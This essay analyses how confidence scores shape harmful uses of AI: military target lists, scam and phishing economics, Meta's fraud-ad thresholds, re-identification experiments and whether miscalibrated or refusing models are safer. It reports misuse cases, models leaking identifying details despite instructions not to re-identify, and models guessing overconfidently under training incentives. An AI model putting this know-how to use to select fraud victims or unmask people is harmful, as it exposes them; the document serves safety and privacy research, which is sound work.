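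Delay also carries a risk, since a militant may move or attack in the meantime. The targeting centre had about 300 soldiers. If all of them had done nothing but check names for eight hours a day, spending five hours on each of 37,000 names would have taken 77 days. At 20 seconds a name, they could have finished in under an hour. An army that wanted to strike thousands of people within weeks could not have spent five hours checking each of them, but the army itself chose how many people to strike.

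This fits the prediction that operators use low thresholds and few checks when their mistakes harm other people. It also complicates the claim that confidence makes a system usable. The army seems to have relied on Lavender because of the measured 90%, yet officers reportedly kept using it at thresholds where precision must have been lower. The army may therefore have needed a good figure only to start using the system.

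The Israeli military says that AI tools help it produce more targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy", and that they have often helped to reduce civilian casualties (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025, *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*). Its statement gives no error rate. An intelligence officer told the same reporters of targeting mistakes caused by faulty machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew, although someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check the translations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence suggests gains in speed more than in accuracy.

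Individual checks also let an operator learn that precision has changed. An army that stops them after one good sample will not notice when a lower threshold, a broader definition or a wave of people swapping phones makes its lists worse. Repeating the sample would take relatively little work. Each time the threshold changed, the army could check 300 random names for five hours each. This would take 1,500 hours, or five hours for each of the centre's 300 soldiers, and would measure precision to within three or four percentage points.

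Even a perfect sample could not replace the checks, because it can show that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list are there by mistake, but not which ones.

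## Does confidence filtering matter to fraudsters?

A fraudster who pursues the wrong target loses their own time and money, whereas an army that strikes the wrong person bears little of the harm. By the earlier cost rule, fraudsters should care who is likely to pay. How much they should care depends on the cost of a failed attempt, which AI can cut from dollars to cents. Researchers have measured how a confidence threshold affects re-identification, but for fraud most of the argument relies on economic models.

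### Why scammers say they are from Nigeria

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats choosing victims as a classification problem. A few people in a population are viable, meaning they would pay if a scammer pursued them. Pursuing a viable person brings a net gain G, and pursuing anyone else loses C. The scammer can't see who is viable, but can score each person on visible traits, such as where they live or work. The cost rule then gives a threshold of C ÷ (G + C), so if G is nine times C, the scammer needs a 10% chance of success.

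That 10% stays the same however rare victims are, but the lower the base rate, the higher the score needed to reach it. If d is the density of victims (the base rate of viable people), the evidence about a person needs a likelihood ratio of at least

(1 − d) ÷ d × C ÷ G

If the gain is nine times the cost, the ratio must be at least 1 when one person in ten is viable and at least 11 when one in 100 is. Herley works out both cases for a scammer who ranks people with an AUROC of 0.9. In a population of a million, the results would be as follows.

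| | One in 10 viable | One in 100 viable |
|---|---|---|
| Viable people | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of them the scammer pursues | 81.8% | 34% |
| Victims | 81,800 | 3,400 |
| Failed attempts | about 164,000 | about 13,000 |

The density of viable people falls tenfold, but the number of victims falls 24-fold, because the scammer has to ignore most of those who remain. If a failed attempt costs $1 and a victim brings in $9, profit drops by 97%, from about $570,000 to about $18,000.

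Ranking ability matters most when victims are very rare. Suppose 2,000 people out of 200 million are viable victims, and the gain from a successful scam is 100 times the cost of an attempt. By Herley's curves, a scammer with an AUROC of 0.99 could profitably pursue about 640 of them. That number falls to about 70 with an AUROC of 0.95 and about four with 0.9. But a scammer would need data on many past victims to learn to rank people that well, and there is little such data when victims are rare.

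Email scammers can do selective prediction without a confidence score, because their targets sort themselves. Sending the first message takes almost no money or effort, and most of the work starts when someone replies. The replies that waste the most work come from people who correspond for a while and then back out. Herley argues that a far-fetched story about West African millions keeps these people from replying at all. Some people who would have paid ignore it too, but those who do answer are unusually gullible, so a larger share of the conversations end in payment.

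The evidence for this explanation is weak. Herley cites a website that catalogues scam emails, 51% of which mention Nigeria and another 34% some other West African country. These figures fit the model, but they would also fit if scammers copied messages that had worked for others. Herley reports no direct test of the explanation, such as sending believable and far-fetched versions of the same scam and comparing how many replies and payments each one brought in.

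### What automation changes

Suppose a successful scam brings in $2,000. If a failed attempt costs $20 of labour, the scammer needs about 1 in 100 attempts to succeed to break even. If software handles the conversation and a failure costs 10 cents, about 1 in 20,000 is enough.

This can reverse the advantage of the far-fetched email. In the invented example below, a believable email gets ten times as many replies but only a few more victims.

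| Opening message | Replies | Victims | Profit at $20 per failure | Profit at 10 cents per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 1,000 | 12 | $4,240 | $23,901 |
| Far-fetched | 100 | 8 | $14,160 | $15,991 |

The four extra victims are worth nearly 900 extra failures if each failure costs 10 cents, but not if it costs $20. If the model is right, scammers who automate their conversations should switch to more believable messages. Researchers could look for this change in collections of scam emails.

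Cheap contact also reduces the financial risk of fraud. Herley considers a scammer who has $10,000, spends $20 per attempt and succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries. The scammer has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding the first victim, so someone with a small budget has to stick to the safest prospects. At 10 cents per attempt, the same budget pays for 100,000 tries, and the scammer is almost certain to find a victim.

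Confidence can still matter when pursuing each target costs only 10 cents, if victims are rare enough. Herley guesses that one person in 10,000 or 100,000, or even fewer, would fall for the Nigerian scam. At one in 10,000, a scammer who automatically pursued everyone would spend about $1,000 for each victim, who would yield $2,000. At one in 100,000, the cost would rise to about $10,000 per victim, and the scammer would have to choose targets again.

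Some steps also remain expensive. Emptying a bank account often requires recruiting and managing money mules, people who move stolen funds for a criminal. Failed attempts can also expose the operation. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, point out that when malware sends messages from a victim's account, a single suspicious recipient can alert the victim and end the attack. If one failure in 1,000 led to a loss of $500, each failure would cost another 50 cents on average, and the threshold would rise from 0.005% to 0.03%. A fraudster could therefore contact everyone automatically but keep the expensive steps for the people who seem most likely to pay.

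AI could also make victims less rare by fitting the scam to the person. Herley shows that scammers do worse when people are vulnerable to different scams. In the example where one person in 100 is viable, the scammer reaches 34% of potential victims if they would all fall for the same scam, but only 2% if they are split evenly among 20 scams. Carlini and colleagues argue that criminals have had to choose between reaching many people and tailoring attacks to a few, and that language models could let them tailor attacks to many. A fraudster who always knew which of the 20 scams suited a person could reach 34% again. But choosing the scam requires another prediction, and a wrong one wastes the attempt.

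### Profiling and phishing in experiments

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link, on 101 volunteers who had signed up to receive targeted marketing. An ordinary scam email got 12% of its recipients to click, and an email by human experts got 54%. Personalised emails that an AI system researched and wrote on its own also got 54%, and those that a person could correct got 56%. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the fully automated emails could plausibly be between 35% and 71%.

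The AI system searched the web and wrote a profile of each volunteer. Of these profiles, 88% were accurate and useful, 8% described the right person but had little information, and 4% described somebody else. The volunteers had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, which made them easier to find. Doing the same work by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes per person, which costs about $19 at the average US wage. The AI system did it for about four cents. The $20 and 10 cents in the earlier example are therefore realistic for this part of a scam.

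Heiding and colleagues also estimated profits. They assumed that each victim brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to payment, a rate they took from legitimate online marketing. They also assumed that an expert's email takes half an hour of labour and an automated one takes a minute. At US wages, their numbers imply the following:

| | Expert email | Automated email |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per email | $17.29 | $0.63 |
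| Chance of payment needed to break even | 12.7% | 0.46% |
| Estimated average chance of payment | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The expert would need targets who are ten times as likely to pay as the average person, while the automated phisher can profit from average targets and doesn't need to select them. But this depends heavily on the borrowed figure. If only 0.6% of clicks led to payment, the lowest rate the researchers considered, the average chance would be 0.3%, and even the automated phisher would need better-than-average targets.

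The calculation leaves out the work of turning a click into money, which is most of what email scammers do. It also assumes that phishers know nothing about their targets when they choose them, so it can't show how much a good ranking of targets would help.

Heiding and colleagues graded the profiles themselves instead of using a confidence score to choose targets. A score that flagged the bad profiles would have been worth little. Checking an email took them about a minute, which costs 58 cents at US wages. An average email brings in about $1.72 in their model, so correcting the 4% of profiles that described the wrong person would add at most about seven cents per email.

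Carlini and colleagues tested how well language models can find material for theft or blackmail once a criminal has access to someone's files. They argue that a model's mistakes hardly matter to such a criminal, because if 10% of attempts fail, the criminal loses only 10% of the value. That holds when a failure loses the criminal almost nothing. If each failure lost nine times what a success earned, a 10% failure rate would wipe out the profit.

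In half a million emails from the energy company Enron, a language model found over 600 passwords with a precision above 95%. A conventional search tool found slightly more than 300, with a precision just below 70%. The model cost $60–100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool. Carlini and colleagues calculate that the model is the better choice if a password is worth more than 40 cents, assuming a person can remove false positives for free. Including the cost of that work would favor the model further, because a smaller share of its results are false positives.

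Precision was far lower in a search of a million images from the web. The model flagged 210 as financially sensitive, but only 12 were, a precision of about 6%. At roughly one cent per image, the search would cost about $10,000, or more than $800 for each sensitive image. Checking the 210 flagged images by hand would add little to that cost, so a better confidence score would save the criminal almost nothing, and a cheaper model would help much more.

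These precision figures come from checking the results by hand afterwards, not from a confidence threshold. To search 680 audio recordings, Carlini and colleagues had a model rate each one against a set of criteria, but they don't report how reliable the ratings were. They also suggest, but did not test, that a model could pick out the contacts most susceptible to phishing, which would be much closer to choosing victims by score.

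### What AI companies have seen criminals do

Anthropic (2025) describes a member of a Russian-speaking hacking forum who used Anthropic's model Claude to analyse data stolen from infected computers. Claude sorted the websites that victims had visited into categories, ranked their interests by number of visits, and built a profile of each person. Anthropic calls this "victim prioritization", and it resembles the ranking by visible traits in Herley's model. But Anthropic (2025) mentions no confidence score or threshold in this case, and it doesn't show whether the profiles led to more successful fraud.

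Criminals can sometimes test stolen data instead of estimating whether it works. The same Anthropic report describes a service that checked stolen credit cards before reselling them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a thief whose software searched 1.8 million phone apps for passwords and other access credentials, then passed on the ones it had verified. Testing leaves little need for a confidence score, as it does with security flaws that a model can test itself.

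The 2026 report includes a case in which Claude scored people, though for espionage rather than fraud. A China-based operation that targeted Uyghurs in Syria used Claude to rate potential recruits by how approachable they seemed. Anthropic's summary gives no threshold or accuracy figure for the ratings.

Scams still seem to involve a lot of human labour. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers used an automated chatbot but also prompted ChatGPT by hand. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the criminals the company banned were mostly adding AI to their existing routines instead of building new ones around it. For groups like these, a failed attempt probably costs well over 10 cents, so choosing good targets should still be profitable. A gain of $2,000 is plausible,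 since users in another scam network discussed victims who had lost thousands of dollars, although OpenAI could not verify this.

These cases show that criminals use AI to profile people and sort stolen data. There is no evidence in them that criminals set confidence thresholds or that better confidence scores would earn them more, so those claims still rest on a model.

### When a high threshold protects fraud

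Advertising platforms also use confidence thresholds, but to catch fraudsters. Drawing on internal Meta documents, Horwitz (2025) reported for Reuters that the company banned advertisers only if its automated systems predicted with at least 95% certainty that they were committing fraud. Likely scammers below that threshold could keep advertising but had to pay more to win ad auctions. Meta called these surcharges "penalty bids".

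If Meta's scores are calibrated, nine out of ten advertisers with a score of 90% are fraudsters, and all ten stay on the platform because they fall below the 95% threshold. By the cost rule, that threshold makes sense if banning a legitimate advertiser is 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudulent one. That may well be true for Meta, since it loses revenue when it bans either kind, while users bear most of the harm from the scams. Horwitz does not report whether the scores are calibrated or how much of the fraud falls below the threshold.

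In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion ads with clear signs of fraud every day, and that these earned it about $7 billion a year. That is about 0.13 cents per view. At that price, a fraudster who makes $2,000 from each victim could cover the cost of the ads with one victim per 1.5 million views, or one per 800,000 if a penalty bid doubled the price.

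A lower threshold would have cost Meta revenue. According to a February 2025 document, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of the company's revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135 million. That limit, which also had to cover legitimate ads blocked by mistake, was roughly 4% of the $3.5 billion Meta earned every six months from the ads with clear signs of fraud.

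Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Horwitz that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025.

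Stone said that penalty bids were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. Using them on advertisers below the ban threshold is reasonable in principle, because charging a legitimate advertiser too much does less damage than banning it. But Meta also earns more from each scam ad that still wins an auction, which gives it less reason to find out whether the advertiser is a fraudster.

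Meta's systems may also help fraudsters find victims. According to the documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta chooses ads to match each user's interests. Like a reply to a Nigerian scam email, a click suggests that someone is more likely than average to fall for a scam. The fraudster benefits from this targeting without seeing a score or setting a threshold.

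## Would poorly calibrated or silent models be safer?

If people can do more harm with a model that indicates which of its answers are right, developers might consider leaving its confidence badly calibrated, hiding its confidence scores, or training it to refuse certain requests. Whether any of these would work depends on how well current models can distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, and on how easily an operator can extract that information.

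### Where a model's confidence comes from

A language model has no single built-in confidence score. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, compare four ways of obtaining one:

- Ask the model to state a probability.
- Ask the model whether it can answer the question, and measure how much probability it gives to the word "yes".
- Put the same question to the model several times and count how many answers agree. If seven out of ten match, the confidence is 70%.
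- Train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity.

Anyone who can send questions to a model can use stated confidence or repeated answers. Measuring the probability of "yes" requires token probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each word or word fragment is to come next, and a provider can withhold those. A probe requires the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Yang and colleagues found that probes offered a good balance between quality and the computing required. Running a probe takes less computing than generating a single word, while ten repeated answers take ten times as much as one.

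Repeated answers give an estimate of how likely the model is to get a question right in general, which differs from whether a particular answer is right. If a model answers a question correctly on six tries out of ten, the ideal confidence is 60% for the question but 100% or 0% for each answer, depending on whether that answer is right. Agreement between answers can also mislead, because a model that makes the same mistake every time looks certain.

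### Why training changes confidence

Models first learn to predict text in pretraining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains why this tends to produce calibrated probabilities. If a model gave too much probability to some group of statements, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training removes the excess. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well.

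Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure should therefore guess, since guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none. Nine of the ten popular tests that the paper examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so models trained on their preferences learn to sound sure.

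*Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes an open-weight model that was told to give a researcher's birthday only if it knew the date. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Someone who asked once could have believed the answer, but repeating the question would have shown that the model was guessing.

Developers can reward accurate confidence instead. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q with each answer, and subtract the Brier score from its reward:

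reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, a model that states 100% confidence gets an average reward of −0.4, while one that states 30% gets 0.09. The model always does best by stating the true probability p, which gives an average reward of p². Since p² grows with p, the model also gains from choosing the answer most likely to be right.

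A training method from He and colleagues has the same goal. It teaches a model to answer only when its confidence is above a target, although their model fell short of a 90% target. Calibration is thus partly a choice developers make in training, and they could choose not to pursue it.

### Guessing less is not the same as knowing more

The best current models have useful information about which of their answers are right, but the confidence they state isn't always accurate. In Desai and colleagues' authorship test, for example, Claude Fable 5.2's stated confidence was too low, but it was generally higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

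AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, covers a wider range of subjects. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which has 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models can't look anything up, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The company then calculates a "hallucination rate":

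wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

This is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, it was 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

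These differences exaggerate how much the models differ in reliability. The table below gives approximate figures derived from the published scores and the results on the web page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The last column leaves out partly right answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Precision when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 96% |
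| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 58% | 4–5% | 11% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 87% |

Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is about five times Carbon's, but its precision, the share of its answers that are right, is almost as high. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model doesn't get right, which for Fable 5.2 are just 21% of the total. An operator would care more about precision and the number of right answers.

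The rate measures how willing a model is to abstain, not how well calibrated it is. AA-Omniscience collects no confidence scores, so it shows only one operating point for each model. A model that ranks its answers perfectly could still have a high rate if it answers whenever it is 20% sure. A model that never answers has a rate of zero, and Jackson and colleagues point out that it would have come fourth out of 36 on their main score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

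Willingness to abstain can also change a lot while knowledge hardly changes. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest rise in accuracy. The rate can vary even within a single model. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

To be useful, a model has to abstain mainly on questions it would otherwise get wrong. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models each described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly. Gemma-2-9B described 58.7% falsely, while Llama-3.1-8B described only 30.0% falsely because it abstained far more often. Since Llama still got as many right, it seems to have abstained mainly where it would have been wrong.

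Other models abstain less selectively. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist, and the models that most often declined to answer these questions also tended to decline relatively often when the concepts were real. On average, models made up an explanation 33.4% of the time when asked what an invented concept meant, but accepted that it existed only 16.2% of the time when asked that directly. They often had the information to avoid a mistake but didn't use it unless asked whether the concept existed. A model that sounds equally sure of everything may therefore still hold information about which of its answers to trust.

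### Leaving models badly calibrated

Bad calibration could deter an operator who has few known answers to check the model's confidence scores against, such as someone trying to identify careful anonymous users. If the operator knows the scores are unreliable, they may decide that acting on them is too risky.

But the effect depends on whether the scores are too high or too low. System B, for example, got 94 of its top 100 names right and 206 of the other 900. Suppose the operator takes the scores at face value and loses one and a half times as much from a wrong name as it gains from a right one. It will then act only on names scored above 60%.

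| Scores for the top 100 and the other 900 | Right names acted on | Wrong names acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated: 94% and 23% | 94 | 6 |
| Too high: 99% and 70% | 300 | 700 |
| Too low: 40% and 10% | 0 | 0 |

Overconfidence exposes 206 more of the people the operator was looking for and 694 more people who have nothing to do with them. It also hurts the operator, but only after those people have been exposed. Underconfidence protects both groups, but developers would have to train for it deliberately. They are unlikely to get it by neglecting calibration, because rewards for guessing and for sounding sure push models toward overconfidence.

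Underconfidence also works as a safeguard only until the operator tests the model on accounts whose owners are known. If the model names the owners of 50 such accounts with 40% confidence each and gets 47 right, the operator can lower the threshold for accepting a name.

A developer would have to damage the ranking itself to prevent this. If it shuffled half of system B's scores at random, the top 100 would contain about 62 right names instead of 94. But if the shuffling changed with every request, an operator could repeat the request and average the scores to undo it. To damage the ranking permanently, the developer would have to make the model itself worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and it is hard to see how to limit that to harmful uses.

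The proposal makes most sense for populations where nobody knows any of the answers. Even there, bad calibration may add little protection, because scores that are well calibrated for one population are often poorly calibrated for another.

### Hiding the scores

A provider could instead keep the ranking intact but withhold the scores, by keeping token probabilities private and training the model not to state its confidence. This could remove the best signals. In Alves and Vermeersch's comparison, the classifier that read the model's internal state was by far the best at selecting answers.

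Privacy researchers have tried a similar defence against membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Early attacks used the model's confidence, which tends to be higher for records it has trained on, so some defences hid or distorted the scores. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo et al., 2021) introduced attacks that used only the model's final answer. They changed each input slightly and checked whether the answer stayed the same, because answers tend to be more stable for training data. These attacks did about as well as those that used scores, and they defeated defences that only masked confidence. Training methods that limit how much a model can memorise about individual records were a better defence.

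That research was about classifiers, so it doesn't prove that hiding a language model's confidence would fail. But an operator can get a similar substitute for that confidence by asking the model for repeated answers, as in Wen and Li's test on real interviews. An operator can also have a second model judge the first model's answers, much as in Lermen and colleagues' tournament.

These substitutes cost more. Lermen and colleagues' search agent cost $1–4 per person, so running it ten times would cost $10–40. A stalker looking for one person could easily pay that. For 100,000 accounts, the total would rise from $100,000–400,000 to $1–4 million, which could put off an operator who expects little from each match. Hiding scores is therefore a better defence against mass searches than against someone determined to find one person.

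Hiding a model's confidence doesn't work if the model is open-weight, because anyone who runs it can read its token probabilities and train a probe on it. Two of the five most accurate configurations in Wen and Li's test, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were open-weight.

### Refusing to answer

Refusal goes further than hiding a score, because it leaves the operator with no answer to rank. Wen and Li tested a simple version on 143 of their invented interviews. They put an instruction not to re-identify anyone at the start of the prompt, then asked twelve configurations to name the interviewees. Average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, more than with any of their changes to the text. (They chose interviews that at least one configuration had already solved, so 75.1% is higher than these models' accuracy overall.)

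The average hides large differences between models.

| Configuration | Accuracy without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest effort | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal effort | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7% | 47.6% |

Llama 4 Maverick almost completely ignored the instruction and named somebody in 139 of the 143 interviews. Its accuracy implies that it named the right person in 68 of them, so in the other 71 it named only people who had nothing to do with the interview.

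Even the models that withheld names often gathered the evidence. Across all twelve configurations, the interviewee's name still turned up in search results in 43.8% of cases with the instruction, down from 76.6% without it. Of the 989 responses that withheld the name, 37% came after the model had found it, and 58% still included the person's job, employer, research area or other distinguishing details. One response gave a job title, a field and two named institutions, which would be enough to find the person with a search engine.

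Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both had zero accuracy, but Gemini's searches found the right person in 62% of the interviews and Terra's in 18%. Gemini also described the identifying evidence in nearly every response, whereas Terra returned nothing. The two would appear equally safe in a test that checked only whether a model gives a name. Wen and Li recommend checking what a model retrieves as well as its final answer, since an operator who can read the search record doesn't need the model to state the name.

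An operator who writes the prompt would also leave the instruction out. To protect people, the provider would have to add the instruction or train the model to behave that way without it. Either safeguard may be lost when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it independently.

Providers also have to recognise harmful requests. The stages of Lermen and colleagues' attack, such as summarising posts and comparing two profiles, look like ordinary work when someone requests them separately. In Ko and colleagues' experiments, models even linked people during business analyses without being asked. A model that refuses only when the user states a harmful purpose would not refuse in either case.

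People who publish data can reduce the risk from every model, open or not, by first removing clues to people's identities. In Wen and Li's test, standard software that masks names of people, places and organisations reduced average accuracy only to 62.0%, and at least one configuration still identified 85.3% of the interviewees. Wen and Li then trained a small language model on records of earlier attacks to find phrases that reveal who people are. Deleting those phrases changed 2.6% of the text and reduced accuracy to 35.1%. This can help with interviews and research data, but not with comments people have already posted.

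### What honest users would lose

Honest users benefit from a model's confidence in much the same way operators do. A scientist with more hypotheses than time to test them also wants to know which are most likely to be right. Suppose a model gives a lawyer 100 citations, ten of which are wrong. If the model marks 15 as doubtful, including nine of the wrong ones, the lawyer can check 15 citations instead of 100 and miss only one error.

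Doctors need accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking, because the right threshold depends on the treatment. If treating a patient for tuberculosis makes sense at a probability of 3%, a model that reports 1% when the true probability is 5% could leave a sick patient untreated.

Bad calibration would probably harm a doctor or lawyer with a single question more than it would hinder someone who wants to identify thousands of people. Someone working at that scale has good reason to test the model on known cases and correct its scores. The doctor or lawyer is unlikely to do that, and may not realise that the scores need correcting.

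Making a model less precise can also move harm from one person to another. Wen and Li looked at cases in which the right name appeared in the search results but the model didn't give it as the answer. In 81.6% of these cases, the model named a specific wrong person rather than answering vaguely. Wen and Li warn that sending an attacker after an unrelated person "shifts the harm rather than removing it".

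If a developer shuffles half of system B's scores and the operator still acts on the top 100 names, 32 bystanders take the place of 32 intended victims. The shuffling prevents harm only if it makes the operator stop, which would require an operator who acts only when some minimum share of the names is right, and that minimum would have to be between 62% and 94%. The operator's loss from a wrong name would then be between 1.6 and 15.7 times the gain from a right one. Fraudsters who spend a lot of labour on each target might be in that range. An agency that bears little of the harm from its mistakes probably isn't, and for such an operator better calibration may spare innocent people.

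Refusal doesn't have this drawback when it works, because a model that gives no name doesn't accuse anyone. Refusal also doesn't require poor calibration. When Wen and Li asked GPT-5.6 Terra for names, about 94% of its high-confidence answers were right, and when they told it not to name anyone, it named nobody in 143 interviews at its highest effort setting.

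## Does average accuracy understate dangerous capabilities?

To decide which safeguards a model needs, developers have to find out how much harm people could do with it. Tests of a model's abilities often report an average, such as the share of questions it answers correctly. That average can be misleading if people who would misuse the model act on only some of its answers.

Someone who uses an AI system to name the owners of 1,000 anonymous accounts, looking for people to blackmail, can ignore any name that looks doubtful. Average accuracy still counts the ignored names, even though the wrong ones do the blackmailer almost no harm and the right ones go unused. So it doesn't show how many names the blackmailer could use, and a system with lower average accuracy can be more dangerous.

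A system A that gets 500 of 1,000 names right looks more capable than system B, which got 300 right, including 94 of its top 100. But if system A gives every name the same confidence, about half the names in any selection from its output will be wrong.

| Precision the operator requires | Right names from system A | Right names from system B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 94 |
| 50% | 500 | about 130 |
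| 30% | 500 | 300 |

Average accuracy ranks the two systems correctly for an operator who can accept 50% precision, but incorrectly for one who needs 90%.

Average accuracy can therefore either understate or overstate a dangerous capability. For system B, it understates how reliable the best answers are (94% instead of 30%) but overstates how many people an operator could identify that reliably (94 instead of 300). For system A, it overstates what an operator who needs 90% precision could do. Wen and Li's conclusion that overall accuracy understates the threat of re-identification fits systems like B but isn't true in general.

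The argument also assumes that the operator can choose between targets. A stalker looking for one person can't switch to an easier target, so average accuracy is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the system finds that person, although only the confidence score indicates whether it has.

Real models can also rank differently depending on the measure. On the AA-Omniscience test, Claude Opus 5.5 got more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but its precision was 79%, compared with Carbon's 93%. An operator who needed 90% precision and saw only the answers would choose Carbon. If the operator could also sort Opus's answers by confidence, Opus might do as well or better.

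### How privacy researchers gave up on averages

Researchers who study membership inference (working out whether a record was in a model's training data) have already had this argument. If the data came from patients with a certain disease, the answer can reveal a diagnosis. Researchers used to judge membership inference attacks mainly by balanced accuracy, the share of correct guesses when half the records are from the training data and half are not.

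Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, objected that balanced accuracy treats a missed member and a false positive as equally bad, although an attacker may care only about false positives. Balanced accuracy also averages over all users. They imagine one attack that is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about the rest, and another that has a 50.05% chance of being right about any user. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, but among a million users, only the first attack gives reliable answers about anyone, in this case 1,000 people.

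The simplest real attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's error on it is small, because training reduces the error on training data. Carlini and colleagues tried this on an image classifier, using 25,000 training images and 25,000 others, and got a balanced accuracy of 60%. But among the 1% of images that the attack rated most likely to be training images, it was right only 48% of the time, which is worse than chance. Among the 1% that it rated least likely, it was right every time. The attack could therefore identify with confidence only images that were not in the training data.

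A small error may only mean that an image is easy to recognise. Similarity scores had much the same weakness in re-identification.

Carlini and colleagues proposed a different measure, the share of members an attack finds when the researcher sets its threshold to flag at most 0.1%, or even 0.001%, of non-members. They call this share the true positive rate, another name for recall. They preferred it to precision because it doesn't depend on how common members are, which is often unknown. They rejected AUROC because it averages over all false positive rates, including those above 50%, where no attack is useful.

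The new measure almost reversed the ranking of seven older attacks on the image classifier. Several of these attacks use shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target model.

| What the attack uses | Balanced accuracy | Members found at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier trained on shadow models' outputs | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| A measure of uncertainty, adjusted for each type of image | 59.5% | 0.1% |
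| The model's error | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Changes in the error when noise is added | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| The error, compared with that of models trained without the image | 59.1% | 1.3% |
| The error, compared with a separate threshold for each image | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| Only the most unusual images | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA, the new attack | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The three older attacks with the lowest balanced accuracy found the most members, and all three adjust for how hard each image is. The one with the lowest balanced accuracy also predicts selectively. It considers only the 10% of images least like any other and makes no confident guesses about the rest, so its average accuracy can't be high.

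Carlini and colleagues designed the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) to do well at low false positive rates. It trains 256 shadow models, half with a given image in their training data and half without. It then calculates how many times more likely the target model's confidence would be if the image had been in its training data than if it had not. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified about 2,100 of the 25,000 training images, with about 25 false positives.

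On a harder set of images, LiRA found 27.6% of members at the same false positive rate, compared with 7.4% for the best older attack. The attack that uses only the model's error had a balanced accuracy of 78% on these images but found almost no members at that rate. On text, LiRA was only slightly ahead, with 1.4% against 1.1%.

#### A low false positive rate can still mean low precision

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* that recall at a low false positive rate "has become the standard metric" for how effective these attacks are in practice. Researchers still differ on what counts as low. *DIME* (2026), on image generators, and *LeakBoost* (Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026), on image classifiers, both use 1%, ten times the limit that Carlini and colleagues suggested.

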